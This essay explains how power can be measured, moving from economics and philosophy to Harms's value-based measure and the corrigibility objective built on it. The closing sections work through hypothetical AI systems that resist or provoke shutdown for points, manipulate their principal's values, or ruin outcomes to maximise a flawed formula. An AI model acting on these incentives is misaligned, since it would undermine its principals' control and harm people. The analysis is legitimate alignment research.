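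However, the measure depends on a particular set of goals. Being able to give an event probability p is the same as being able to get expected utility p for somebody who values outcomes in the event at 1 and all others at 0. The measure is therefore an equally weighted average over all-or-nothing goals, and is closely related to POWER. It doesn't predict what agents with those goals would do. The three who want a single candidate would add slips, the three who would accept either of two would remove one, and the other two don't care. Removing a slip scores higher only because the agents who prefer it gain more from it.

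### Counting options

Economists have worked on much the same problem under the name of freedom. In his lecture *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) recalls that the economist Frank Knight thought it a misuse of words to say that someone who can't afford a thing lacks the freedom to buy it, and preferred to say that the person lacks power. Sen observes that economic theory usually judges the range of things a consumer can afford only by the item she chooses, so she would count as no worse off if every other item disappeared. He argues that even if this is right about her interests, how much freedom she has is a separate question.

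Pattanaik and Xu (1990) tried to answer it with three plausible axioms. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, explains them in terms of menus of options:

1. All menus with only one option give equal freedom.
2. A menu of two options gives more freedom than either option alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing one they share, doesn't change which gives more freedom.

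The only ranking that satisfies all three axioms is ranking by the number of options. Suppose that one traveller can only take a bus and another can only take a taxi. They are equally free by the first axiom, and if both also get a bicycle, they are still equally free by the third. Repeating such steps shows that replacing an option with a different one never makes any difference. Adding an option always increases freedom, by the second and third axioms, so only the number of options matters.

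Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this principle "naive". Foster traces it to the first axiom. Weakening the other two axioms allows only further rankings in which options beyond some number don't count, including one in which all menus rank equally.

Sen (1990), in *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice*, replied to Pattanaik and Xu in the same issue of the journal, objecting that counting options ignores what they are worth. In an example Foster adapts from Sen, counting gives the same score to a menu whose options are great, terrific and wonderful and a menu whose options are bad, awful and dismal.

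Foster instead considers all the preferences a person might turn out to have. One menu gives more freedom than another if its best option is at least as good under all of those preferences and better under some. If all of them rank the three good options above the three bad ones, any menu with a good option gives more freedom than any menu without one. But if the person might have any preferences at all, menus can be ranked only when one contains the other. Tarsney's inclusion relation applies the same idea to lotteries, since one set of lotteries contains another exactly when its best lottery is at least as good under every utility function.

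Kenneth Arrow, whose proposal Foster also describes, gave each possible preference a probability and scored each menu by the expected value of its best option. This ranks all menus, much as POWER ranks all states. The ranking depends on the probabilities, and when every preference is possible and equally likely, it can be the same as ranking menus by their number of options.

Tarsney's two relabelled relations have the same weakness as Pattanaik and Xu's first axiom, because they treat all outcomes as interchangeable. Tarsney notes that the ordinary concept of power is ambiguous on this point. Power can naturally be understood as an agent's ability to bring about what the agent itself desires, in which case it matters which outcomes the agent can reach. Tarsney sets this meaning aside because a measure that depends on an agent's desires can't predict the agent's behaviour when nobody knows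 those desires.

Suppose there are three possible outcomes for Mara's valley: a flood, a harvest with the sluice gate painted red, and a harvest with the gate painted blue. If we rank positions by relabelling outcomes, Mara has as much power when she can only choose the gate's colour as when she can choose between the flood and the harvest with the red gate. Almost everybody would disagree. Ranking by plain inclusion avoids this mistake only because it doesn't rank the two positions at all.

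Sen's criticism seems to suggest considering only preferences that somebody could reasonably have. But if all of those preferences rank both harvests above the flood, Foster's method gives Mara more freedom when she chooses the colour than when she decides whether to flood the valley. This may be right for freedom, since being able to do something she would never want adds nothing to her opportunities. It is wrong for power, because her neighbours would have good reason to treat her with care if she could drown their crops. As with the loyal woman who could betray her friend, an option can add to somebody's power because of what it would do to other people.

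### Absolute power

Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. In the original example, Mara would have absolute power if she could appoint any of the three candidates as warden. Every point in the triangle would then be available to her, so inclusion and relabelled inclusion both rank this position above every other.

The interiority relations give the same ranking, except for positions from which the agent can already rule something out for certain. They rank appointing the warden above adding slips, however many Mara may add, but not above removing a slip. Somebody who only wants to keep Piet out can do so by removing his name, and gains nothing from also being able to appoint the warden.

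In practice, probably nobody can bring about whatever they like with certainty, but Tarsney points out that coming close is almost as attractive. Suppose Mara can give any candidate a 98% chance and leave the other two with 1% each. Somebody who only wants to avoid Piet would still prefer to remove his slip, but only because it raises the chance of avoiding him from 99% to 100%. If agents' likings for the candidates are independent and uniformly distributed, about 98% of agents would choose this near-absolute power over removing a slip, whereas only a third would choose adding two slips over removing one.

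The difficulty of ranking other positions therefore matters less if future AI systems have a good chance of gaining something close to absolute power. Tarsney expects most agents that maximise expected utility to be tempted to seek power in that situation, unless seeking it has very large downsides or their prospects without it are already very good. But AI systems may be in a world like today's, where even the most powerful can't hope for anything like absolute power, and seeking power is risky and rules out attractive alternatives such as a quiet private life. In that case, Tarsney thinks the results may be of little use for predicting what AI systems will do.

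One person's absolute power in this sense need not reduce anyone else's. The decision tree takes other people's responses as given, so everyone in a group of friends can have absolute power over the choice of pizza if each would give way to any of the others.

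## Comparing outcomes under different values

The models behind the earlier measures cannot represent a servant who reads a queen's face and brings her favourite dish before she orders. In 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a definition that can handle this case. Under it, an agent has power over part of the world when her values affect it through her actions. The value-based measure is how much better things turn out, judged by her values, when her action comes from those values than when it comes from different ones.

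Harms wanted to define what it would mean for an AI to empower the people it serves, but warned readers not to take the formulas very seriously. In 2025 Harms found a serious flaw in using them as an AI's objective. The formulas are still worth studying as a way to measure power, because they distinguish getting what one wants from getting it through one's own actions.

### Two routes from wanting to getting

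The model is a causal graph with four boxes. The *environment* is everything that helps shape the agent's values, such as her genes or any brainwashing. Her *values* are a function that scores outcomes. Her *actions* are what she deliberately does. The *domain* is the part of the world in question, such as her diet or whether Bob likes her. Arrows run from the environment to the other three boxes, from values to actions, and from actions to the domain.

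Another arrow runs directly from values to the domain. It represents the ways people reveal what they want without meaning to, such as blushing or tone of voice. If a servant acts on the queen's expression, the queen's values affect her dinner by this second route. Harms counts only the route through her actions as power.

Harms also assumes that, in any environment, every possible set of values has a nonzero chance of being the agent's, so it always makes sense to ask what she would have done if she had wanted something else. But this assumption also gives the measure the same problem that Goldman's analysis has with the man who can't bring himself to want a red sweet.

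### The formula

For an agent with values *v* in environment *x*, Harms defines local power as

localPower(x, v) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

Here *d* is the outcome when her action comes from her own values, and *d′* is the outcome when it comes from other values, *v′*. Her own values score both outcomes. The other values come from a fixed reference distribution, Q, and E means the average over Q and over chance. Each outcome depends on an action:

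- The action *a* comes from P(A | x, v), and the outcome *d* from P(D | x, v′, a).
- The action *a′* comes from P(A | x, v′), and the outcome *d′* from P(D | x, v′, a′).

P(A | x, v) is the probability that someone with values *v* would take each action. It describes her likely behaviour, including mistakes, so the formula doesn't assume she finds the best plan. P(D | x, v′, a) is the probability of each outcome, given the environment *x*, the values *v′* that other people can detect, and the action *a*. These probabilities come from whatever beliefs one trusts about how the world works.

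The *v′* in the first line means that the rest of the world responds as if the agent had the other values, even though she acts on her own. The first term therefore measures how well her action would work for her if only her action revealed what she wanted. Servants who follow orders would still bring the right dish, but servants who go by her expression would see the expression of someone with different tastes.

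Averaging over the agent's own values as well gives her power in that environment:

power(x) = E[localPower(x, v)], where *v* also comes from Q

Harms fixes the environment before varying the values because the two can be correlated. Suppose a machine tosses a coin to choose between pizza and cake, then makes the queen love that food and serves it to her. Her dinners always match her tastes. But once we fix the result of the toss, she gets the same dinner whatever she wants, so her power is zero.

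Changing a cause along one route while leaving another route alone is also useful for studying what AI systems have reason to do. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, describe a system that chooses which posts to show a user and is scored on how often she clicks. The posts affect her clicks both directly and by changing her opinions. To isolate the effect through her opinions, one can calculate how often she would click on the usual posts if she had the opinions that some other posts would have given her. Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an *instrumental control incentive* over something if it can change its score by influencing that thing. They prove that one can tell whether such an incentive is possible from the arrows in a causal diagram alone. The arrows don't show how large the effect is, so this analysis can identify something an AI might gain from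 controlling, but it can't measure how much power the AI has over it.

### The queen's dinner

In Harms's example, Queen Alice scores dishes from −100 to 100. She gives pizza 80, cake 10 and broccoli −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5%. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other two dishes 15%.

She therefore gets pizza with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.645, and cake and broccoli with probability 0.1775 each. Her expected value is 0.645 × 80 + 0.1775 × 10 − 0.1775 × 50 = 44.5. For the second term, Q gives each dish an independent random score, so someone with values from Q is equally likely to order any of the three. By Alice's own values, a random dish is worth (80 + 10 − 50)/3 = 13.3. Her local power is 44.5 − 13.3, or about 31.

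The table adds some other arrangements. The last column shows how well she actually eats, when both her orders and her facial expressions come from her own values.

| Arrangement | First term | Second term | Local power | How well she eats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servants obey 70% of the time | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31 | 44.5 |
| Servants always obey | 70 | 13.3 | 57 | 70 |
| Servants toss a coin between obeying and reading her face | 41.7 | 13.3 | 28 | 75 |
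| Servants read her face and ignore her orders | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 | 80 |
| Servants always obey, but someone forces her to order pizza | 80 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

She eats best in the two arrangements that give her a power score of zero. When the servants read her face, what she orders makes no difference to what she eats. When someone forces her to order pizza, her order determines what she eats, but her values no longer determine what she orders. The score is zero in both cases because her values don't affect her dinner through her order.

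A score of zero may seem harsh for a queen who always gets her favourite dish, but it is easier to accept if we imagine her servants starting to misread what she wants. Nothing she said to them would help, whereas she could order something else from obedient servants.

The table also shows why the world must respond to *v′* in the first term. If the face-reading servants saw her real expression there, the first term would be 80 and her local power about 67, so she would score higher with servants who ignored her than with servants who always obeyed.

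Local power depends on how much the agent cares about the outcome. With perfectly obedient servants, a queen who scored the three dishes 51, 50 and 49 would have a local power of only 0.85, although she could order just as freely as Alice. Harms chose not to stretch everyone's scores to fill the whole scale, because dinner may be a small part of what a person cares about. Averaging over Q removes the difference, giving both queens a power of about 43 with servants who always obey and about 23 with servants who obey 70% of the time.

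### Why not compare with doing nothing

In an earlier version, Harms compared the agent's action with doing nothing, much as Dahl's formula and Barry's notion of decisiveness do. Harms dropped this baseline because of a case in which an observer waits for the agent to do anything and then arranges the world to suit her. Suppose the servants bring nothing until the queen moves, and she values going without dinner at 0. If she gives an order and they always obey, her action is worth 70 − 0 = 70. If they instead take any movement as a signal to read her face and serve her favourite, her action is worth 80 − 0 = 80. She would seem to have more power in the second case, even though a sneeze would get the same result as an order. Comparing her action with those of people who want other things gives zero, because the servants would read the same face and serve the same dinner after any of those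 actions.

### Choosing the other values

Harms rejected taking *v′* from the values that the agent was likely to have, because somebody could then raise her power by making her values less predictable.

Suppose the only dishes are pizza and cake, and the queen values the one she wants at 1 and the other at 0. She always orders what she wants, and her servants always obey. Let *p* be the probability that she wants pizza. If she wants pizza, she gets 1. Had she acted on values drawn at random from the same distribution, she would have got 1 with probability *p*, so her local power is 1 − *p*. If she wants cake, her local power is *p*. Her average power is therefore 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 0 if she is certain to want pizza, and about 0.02 if she is 99% likely to want it. If somebody then changed her tastes so that she was equally likely to want either dish, her average power would be 0.5, about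 twenty-five times as high, although her servants would be no more obedient.

An AI that tried to increase this number would have a reason to make people's values more random. Fixing Q in advance removes the reason, because nothing the AI does to people can change Q. (It doesn't follow that an AI would leave their values alone, which Harms tried to ensure by other means.)

Harms suggests making simple sets of values more likely than complicated ones, and admits that this is somewhat arbitrary. Treating all values as equally likely works for three dishes, but usually there are infinitely many possible values. Simplicity also depends on the language used to describe the values, and it is a poor guide to what people care about. "As many paper clips as possible" is a much simpler goal than "a happy childhood for my daughter". Habryka's objection to averaging over goals therefore applies here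 too, because if Q gives Mara's porch lamp and her sluice gate the same weight, she counts as having equal power over both.

The subtraction solves one of the problems with POWER, because Mara no longer counts as more powerful just for liking a gate that has rusted in place.

### A comparison with Goldman

Goldman's analysis also depends on what would happen if a person wanted something else. To compare it with the measure, suppose that Mara values the gate position she wants at 1 and the other at 0, and that she is equally likely under Q to want the gate open or shut. If her lever works, she gets 1 by acting on her own wish and an average of 1/2 by acting on a random one. Her power is the difference, 1/2, which is the maximum for a choice between two positions. If the gate has rusted in place, her power is 0. The measure agrees with Goldman's analysis in both cases.

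A numerical score is useful when power is a matter of degree. The woman who has time to try fifty of a safe's thousand combinations scores 0.025, 5% of what she would score if she knew the combination. The score can also be negative. Mara scores −1/2 when a mechanic has secretly reversed her lever, because acting on her wishes defeats them. Her channel-capacity empowerment is still one bit.

Treating power as a matter of degree also helps with the question of when someone has it. *Power, time, and cost* is Goldman's reply to the philosopher David Braybrooke, who had objected that Goldman's analysis attributes powers to people too early. It implies, for example, that Richard Nixon already had the power in 1940 to nominate a particular Chief Justice thirty years later. Braybrooke thought that Nixon may have had the ability to acquire this power, but did not have it yet. On the value-based measure,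 Nixon's score in 1940 depends on whose beliefs we use for the probabilities. Given what anybody knew then, his wanting a certain person on the court would have made almost no difference to that person's chances, so he had almost no power over the nomination. Someone who knew how his career would go would assign him much more power.

The two approaches differ when other people react to what a person wants. Suppose a spiteful neighbour watches Mara's face. If he sees that she wants the gate open, he locks it shut. Otherwise he leaves it to her lever. The gate is therefore shut whatever she wants, and on Goldman's analysis she has no power over it. But the value-based measure gives her 1/4, half the score for full control. This is because the first term includes a combination that never occurs, in which Mara pulls the lever like someone who wants the gate open but has the face of someone who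 wants it shut. Here is the calculation:

| What Mara wants | First term | Second term | Local power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate open | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Gate shut | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Mara would have some power over the gate if she learned to hide her feelings, but she hasn't learned to, and most people would side with Goldman. Wanting something different would change both what she does and how her neighbour treats her. If we let only her actions change, we can miss an obstacle that she would meet every time.

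The two measures disagree in the opposite direction if a kind neighbour guesses her wishes and sets the gate accordingly. The gate would be wherever she wanted it, so the simple form of Goldman's analysis gives her power, while the value-based measure gives her 0. But Arash Abizadeh's *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* lists Goldman among the theorists who hold that power works only through actions. If that is part of Goldman's analysis, Goldman and Harms agree about the kind neighbour.

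### Wishes that come true unasked

Abizadeh thinks a definition of power should not require actions. A mafia godfather's henchmen may work out what he wants and do it without being told. A gangster who has to plead with his men and bribe them would envy this. On Abizadeh's account, the godfather has power because the results would change if his preferences changed. Someone who enjoys clean water from a system that needs no maintenance benefits without having power, because the taps would still supply water if she came to prefer a different drink.

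A defender of the value-based measure has a good answer for some godfathers. If a godfather's henchmen fear that he will have them killed, he has a lot of power over whether they live, since he can give the order. The measure shows this if we choose their survival as the domain instead of the crime they committed for him. This also fits the ordinary view of the neighbour who serves Mara out of fear.

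But Abizadeh also describes an old godfather who can't leave his bed and can no longer punish anyone. His men keep guessing his wishes and carrying them out because they can't imagine any other life. If they never wait for instructions, the measure gives him 0 power over everything they do for him, and there is no threat to measure instead. People would probably still call him powerful, at least while his men guessed correctly. Harms designed the measure to give 0 in such cases because an AI that arranged everything to suit people without listening to them would leave them unable to correct it. That is a good reason for an AI's objective to require actions, but it doesn't show that the word "power" requires them.

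Another of Abizadeh's cases is harder to represent on Harms's graph. A small business owner can't move away, but hundreds of others can, and the government keeps taxes low to stop them leaving. If business conditions changed so that they all preferred higher taxes and better schools, the government would provide those. Abizadeh says the owner has power because policy follows his preferences as they change along with everyone else's. But on the graph we change only his values, which doesn't affect policy, so he scores 0. This seems the better answer, because policy would follow a hermit's preferences just as closely if he always happened to agree with the local businesses.

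### Do preferences belong in a measure of power?

Political scientists who study voting have had a related argument about whether a measure of someone's power should depend on what they want.

Suppose a federal government needs the approval of at least one of two provinces to pass a law. Traditional voting-power indices measure how often each party's vote is decisive, regardless of what the parties want. The Banzhaf index, for example, gives the federal government 3/4 and each province 1/4. But suppose the federal government can offer one province a tiny share of the benefits and go to the other if the first refuses. A province that prefers a little to nothing will accept, and the federal government will keep almost everything. Some researchers concluded that the provinces have almost no power, and that an index should reflect this.

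Braham and Holler (2005), in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, replied that this confuses what a player can do with what it is willing to do. They compare this confusion to that of a child in a Lewis Carroll story who says he can't learn any more if he doesn't like to. They argue that if power is the ability to affect an outcome, a measure of a player's power can't refer to that player's own preferences about affecting it, so power depends only on the options that the rules of the game give each player. They add that a province that doesn't know whether the other has already refused can hold out for more, and the federal government may have to agree. The province's weakness in the original story therefore comes from what everybody knows, not from its preferences.

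Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, answered that a player's preferences affect its options because other people respond to them. For example, what Muammar Gaddafi could buy with Libya's oil money depended on what foreign governments thought he wanted to do with imported chemicals and machine parts. When he changed his aims, he could do things that had been impossible before. So even someone who wants to know only a player's options has to know something about that player's preferences.

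Napel and Widgrén also doubted that there is a sharp line between being unable and being unwilling. Someone with claustrophobia never takes the lift when there are stairs, and neither does someone determined to get more exercise. Braham and Holler would count the lift as an option only for the second person. Napel and Widgrén point out that strong dislikes shade into phobias, so an all-or-nothing rule will misclassify some cases.

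Part of the disagreement was a misunderstanding. Both sides accept that power concerns outcomes, not how much a player enjoys them. Napel and Widgrén suspect that Braham and Holler were really criticizing a 1999 index by Bernard Steunenberg, Dieter Schmidtchen and Christian Koboldt, which measures a player's power by the player's average utility. On such an index, a voter with no influence could score well because decisions tended to go her way. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg defended the general approach again in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index* (2011).

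The value-based measure relies heavily on preferences but still answers most of Braham and Holler's objections. Because it averages over Q, an agent's score doesn't depend on what she actually wants. A province that would never refuse an offer keeps the power to refuse, because it would refuse if it had different values. Subtracting the second term removes the credit for outcomes that merely happen to suit a player. The measure can also handle some cases between unwillingness and inability. If the person with claustrophobia would manage to get into the lift one time in five when she really wanted to, her action has a probability of 0.2, and nobody has to decide whether taking the lift is one of her options.

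The formula deals less well with Gaddafi's case. Suppose foreign suppliers can tell what a ruler wants and refuse to sell to half of the rulers in Q. The formula then assigns every ruler roughly half as much power over a shipment as he would otherwise have, whether or not the suppliers would refuse him in particular. To represent the change in Gaddafi's position, we would have to treat the suppliers' opinion of him as part of the environment and hold it fixed while we vary his aims. Holding it fixed is reasonable if they rely on last year's intelligence reports, but not if they would notice at once that he had changed.

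### When the agent is an AI

Harms had humans in mind, but the formula applies equally to an AI if we can say what the AI's values are. Harms treats a system as having values when describing it as pursuing goals efficiently summarises its behaviour. We could describe a rock as wanting to do nothing, but this tells us nothing useful about it. A system can have values without calculating any score before it acts, and its values need not match the reward used in its training.

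Suppose that an AI system that only obeys now controls Mara's gate, and that she is equally likely to ask for either position. We could say that the system is just part of the machinery, like a lever, in which case it has no values to vary and so no power. But if it understands her requests and pursues the goal of carrying them out, its training could have given it a different goal, such as doing the opposite of what she asks, always keeping the gate open, or always keeping it shut.

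Suppose these four goals are equally likely under Q and the assistant always succeeds in acting on its goal. Because the assistant is obedient, Mara gets what she asked for every time. If it instead acted on one of the four goals chosen at random, she would get what she asked for half the time. The assistant's local power is therefore 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The same calculation gives 1/2 for an assistant that always keeps the gate open.

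So an obedient assistant can have as much power as a disobedient one. This agrees with the ordinary judgment that Mara has power over the farmer downstream even if she would never cut off his water. Obedience affects how the assistant uses its power, but reducing that power requires making the gate's final position depend less on the assistant's goals.

Supervision can reduce the assistant's power. Suppose that whenever the assistant goes against Mara's request, a supervisor notices and corrects the gate nine times out of ten. Mara still gets what she asks for every time if the assistant is obedient. If its goal is chosen at random, she now gets what she asks for 95% of the time, so the assistant's power falls from 0.5 to 0.05.

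Mara's own power depends on what we assume about the assistant. If we treat its obedience as a fixed part of her environment, she scores the full 1/2 with or without a supervisor. This repeats the mistake of holding Torvald's affection fixed when measuring Nora's power. But Harms also averages power over possible environments, so we can account for uncertainty about the assistant. Suppose Mara doesn't know which of the four goals the assistant has, and always asks for what she wants.

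| | Assistant's power | Mara's power if the assistant is certainly obedient | Mara's power if all four goals are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Supervisor who corrects 90% of disobedience | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

Without a supervisor, she scores 1/2 with the obedient assistant, −1/2 with the one that does the opposite, and 0 with the two that ignore her, so her average is 0. With a supervisor, she keeps nine-tenths of the power she would have with an assistant certain to obey.

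## What happens when an AI maximises the value-based measure

Harms devised the value-based measure as part of a goal for AI systems called *corrigibility*, or openness to correction. On Liron Shapira's podcast Doom Debates, Harms described a corrigible AI as one that reliably keeps its principal in charge, much as a good personal assistant brings decisions back to the boss, along with any facts the boss may have missed. An off switch is only part of this, since an AI that has one might still manipulate people. Being too weak to resist correction doesn't make an AI corrigible either. Harms said GPT-5 couldn't stop its developers from altering it because it lacked the ability. Harms thinks companies should not try to build superintelligent AI, but recommends corrigibility as the least bad goal for those that try anyway.

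Giving an AI points for obeying a shutdown order doesn't make it corrigible. Suppose an AI gets one point for every paperclip it makes, but if someone orders it to shut down, it can get at most 100 points, for obeying. If it could make trillions of paperclips, it has a strong reason to stop anyone from giving the order. If it could make only fifty, it has a reason to frighten people into ordering the shutdown. Harms wanted the AI's goal to depend on whether the principal is in control, not on which order she gives.

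### From power to corrigibility

What Harms calls *empowerment* is how much more power the principal has because of what the AI does:

empowerment(π) = E[power if the AI follows π] − E[power if the AI follows π₀]

Here π is the AI's policy, π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, and power is the value-based measure. E averages over the environments each policy might lead to. If an AI repairs Mara's rusted gate, her power rises from 0 to 1/2, so the AI's empowerment score is 1/2.

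An AI might raise somebody's power and change what she wants at the same time. Harms therefore added a *similarity* score, which compares the values she is likely to have under the AI's policy with those she would be likely to have if it did nothing. The score is 1 if the probabilities are identical and 0 if they don't overlap at all. It appears in two further definitions:

manipulation(π) = (1 + loss of power) / similarity − 1

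corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × similarity

The loss of power is the amount by which the AI lowers the principal's power, or zero if it doesn't. An AI that jams Mara's lever but leaves her mind alone scores 1/2 for manipulation, although most people would call that sabotage. The AI should maximise corrigibility, which is high only if the principal gains power and her values stay much as they would have been.

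In a simple case with one order, this goal gives the right result. The AI shuts down when its principal orders it to. It waits for the order even if it is almost sure she wants it to shut down, because shutting down early would leave it unable to carry out any other order she might give.

In June 2025 Potham and Harms, citing Harms's work, proposed training AI systems with simulated principals and using a formal measure of corrigibility as the reward. Harms had been more cautious in 2024, warning that it would be a grave mistake to build the training of a very advanced AI around these formulas. Harms had more faith in a carefully chosen set of examples of corrigible behaviour, because people can often see that an AI is behaving badly in a particular case even if they can't write down the rule it has broken.

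### Why the measure rewards ruin

In 2025, while working through a toy problem, Harms found that an AI maximising the value-based measure of power would have a reason to ruin the world.

The algebra is easier to follow if we assume that the principal's order reveals exactly what somebody giving that order would want, and that the AI can bring about any outcome. Let *f*(*v′*, *v*) be the outcome the AI chooses when the principal's face shows values *v′* but her order is what somebody with values *v* would say. The measure then becomes

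power = E[v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))]

where *v* and *v′* come independently from the reference distribution Q. In the subtracted term, her face and her order always match. In the other term, they match only when *v* and *v′* happen to be the same.

Harms had expected the AI to score highest by obeying. In the positive term, the order tells the AI what *v* is, so it can do what *v* favours. In the subtracted term, everything the AI sees points to *v′*, so it can't deliberately do what *v* would hate. But Harms had overlooked that the AI can compare the face with the order. If they differ, the AI obeys. If they match, it makes the world as bad as it can according to as many possible values as it can. This never lowers its score, because the two terms are equal and cancel whenever *v* and *v′* are the same.

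People's orders usually do match their values. An AI following this policy would therefore obey only in situations that hardly ever arise.

To see the size of the incentive, suppose Mara's valley has one spare plot of land, and she is equally likely under Q to want a park, a school or a clinic on it. Whichever she wants is worth 1 to her, and the other two are worth 0. The AI could also poison the valley, which is worth −1 to her whatever she wants. An obedient AI builds what she asks for. A ruinous AI builds what she asks for only if her face shows that she wants something else, and otherwise poisons the valley.

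| | Probability | Obedient AI | Ruinous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v* and *v′* are the same | 1/3 | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 − (−1) = 0 |
| *v* and *v′* differ | 2/3 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| Average | | 2/3 | 4/3 |

Ruin scores twice as much as obedience, and no policy could score more than 4/3 in this example.

When Mara wants a park and asks for one, her own opinion of the result appears in the measure once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This leaves the opinions of people who would have wanted a school or a clinic, with a minus sign. The AI therefore has a reason to bring about whatever most other possible people would hate. It has no reason to hurt Mara in particular, but she would probably hate most of those outcomes too. Because Q covers many values that nobody on Earth holds, Harms thought the AI might also try to make things terrible for aliens.

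This policy requires the AI to see what the principal really wants. If it saw only her orders, poisoning the valley every time would score 0, while obedience would still score 2/3. But an advanced AI would probably know its principal well.

A related problem arises even if the AI doesn't read anyone's face. Harms noticed it in 2024 but wasn't sure how worrying it was. Suppose the AI builds Mara the park she asks for and also wrecks every school and clinic in the valley. Someone who cares only about parks still scores this as 1, but someone who cares about schools or clinics scores it as −1. If the AI treats every order this way, the positive term is 1 and the subtracted term is −1/3, so this behaviour also scores 4/3.

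### Two attempted repairs

Harms considered two changes to the formula. One is to drop the subtracted term and maximise only E[v(f(v′, v))]. The other is to add another layer of counterfactual values, *v\**, which also come from Q:

E[v(f(v′, v))] − E[v(f(v\*, v′))]

The face and the order are now independent in both terms, so they match equally often in each. The table shows how four policies score in Mara's valley.

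| What the AI does | Original measure | No subtracted term | Extra layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds what she asks for | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Builds it only if she doesn't want it, and otherwise poisons the valley | 4/3 | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| Builds it and wrecks what people with other values care about | 4/3 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignores what she asks for and builds what her face shows she wants | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

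With either change, plain obedience scores higher than poisoning the valley, but the margin shrinks as the number of possible values grows. With a thousand equally likely wishes, obedience would score 1 and poisoning the valley 0.998 without the subtracted term. With the extra layer, the scores would be 0.999 and 0.998. Both formulas average over a thousand possible faces for each order, only one of which matches the order, so they give almost no weight to the situation the AI will nearly always be in. A perfect maximiser would still obey, but an AI that had learned only an approximate version of the formula might not.

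Harms was not satisfied with either repair. Without the subtracted term, the AI has more reason to act on whatever values are most common in Q when an order is ambiguous. If Mara tells it only to do something useful with the plot, and most possible people want a park, it builds a park. Harms worried about a more serious case. If most possible people would want the AI to gather power on their behalf, an AI with unclear orders would gather power until somebody clarified them. It would still have a reason to give its principal a good way to express herself, since it could serve her better if it knew exactly what she wanted.

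Harms added the extra layer to stop the AI from making any use of the principal's face. This works inside the formula, because the face no longer carries any information about the values used to score the outcome. In the real world the face does carry that information, and nobody can say how a policy chosen on a false assumption will behave there. Harms concluded that designers would have to teach the AI to ignore its principal's inner wishes, not just assume that it can't detect them. The extra layer also makes the formula more complicated, and Harms didn't think the result captured what people mean by power. The formula still has a minus sign in front of somebody's values, which is why spiteful obedience still scores 4/3.

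A reader later suggested subtracting only half as much. In Mara's valley, obedience and ruin then both score 5/6. With four equally likely wishes instead of three, ruin scores 1 and obedience 0.875. For any fixed fraction, however small, ruin scores higher than obedience if there are enough possible wishes.

Harms discarded the formulas, except as a cautionary tale, and added warnings to the essays that had introduced them. Apparently none of the researchers who had read them had noticed the flaw, though Harms doubted that many had checked the mathematics closely. Harms still thinks corrigibility is a better goal for an AI than human values in general, partly because people might be able to recover from narrowly missing it.

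### Changing what the principal wants

Even without the flaw, an AI that maximised only its principal's power would have no reason to leave her values alone. Because Q is fixed, changing her values does not by itself raise or lower her power. Queen Alice, who orders her favourite dish 90% of the time, has an average power of about 43 if her servants always obey. A drug that stopped her from ever ordering the wrong dish, but also gave her completely different tastes, would raise her power to 50, so the AI would give it to her.

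The similarity term would discourage this, but it would also discourage honest teaching. Harms suggested calculating similarity as *e*^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Suppose Mara is equally likely to want her gate open or shut. The AI repairs the gate and shows her an accurate flood forecast, after which she is 90% likely to want it shut. The similarity score is about 0.69, so the AI's corrigibility score is 0.5 × 0.69 ≈ 0.35. If it had repaired the gate without showing her the forecast, it would have scored 0.5. A drug with the same effect on her wishes would have lowered the score by the same amount as the forecast did.

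Harms acknowledged in 2024 that the term would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, pointed out that it would also stop the AI from defending people against other manipulators. Suppose a neighbour will drug Mara unless the AI stops him, and the drug would make her 90% likely to want the gate shut. If the AI stops him, she remains equally likely to want it open or shut. The similarity score is then 0.6, so protecting her reduces the AI's score by 40%. Harms agreed and said the problem was even worse. The AI couldn't let people protect themselves with tools it had given them, and in the extreme case it might manipulate them on behalf of whoever would otherwise have done so.

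Harms's partial answer was to compare the AI's behaviour with freezing briefly, rather than with doing nothing for longer. In this version, the AI has a tiny chance each minute of freezing until the next. The similarity term would compare what the principal wants with what she would want if the AI had just frozen. The AI could build her a fortress against manipulators at her request, because freezing for one minute would hardly affect her values.

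But this version would also allow slow manipulation. If the AI raises the chance that Mara wants the gate shut from 50% to 90% in 400 equal steps, the similarity score for each step is almost exactly 1. Even multiplied together, the 400 scores give about 0.999, compared with 0.69 for the same change made all at once.

Wei Dai was also disappointed because Harms's earlier essays had sounded more optimistic. Corrigibility had been attractive because nobody would need to understand human values to build a safe AI, but avoiding manipulation seemed to require that understanding. Harms replied that the AI would need to develop a rough understanding of human values, but its designers would not have to supply one in advance.

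Another reader suggested that each instruction should allow a normal amount of influence. An AI asked to teach somebody philosophy could change her views roughly as much as philosophy lessons usually do. Harms thought this was promising, but imagined a propagandist who gives resources to any AI that brainwashes its principal. The AI might use its permitted influence to get those resources instead of to teach, so a rule would have to cover the kind of influence as well as the amount.

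In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Steven Byrnes reviews several other ways of separating good advice from manipulation and finds none that would solve the problem. One is to have the AI give people information without caring what they end up wanting. Byrnes objects that explaining a difficult subject well requires noticing when listeners are confused and trying to correct them. An AI that did this would care what people ended up believing, and what people believe affects what they want. Another is to ask whether the AI is moving a person towards or away from what she would conclude after unlimited reflection. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but isn't sure that such reflection has a definite result and doesn't know how to train an AI to care about it.

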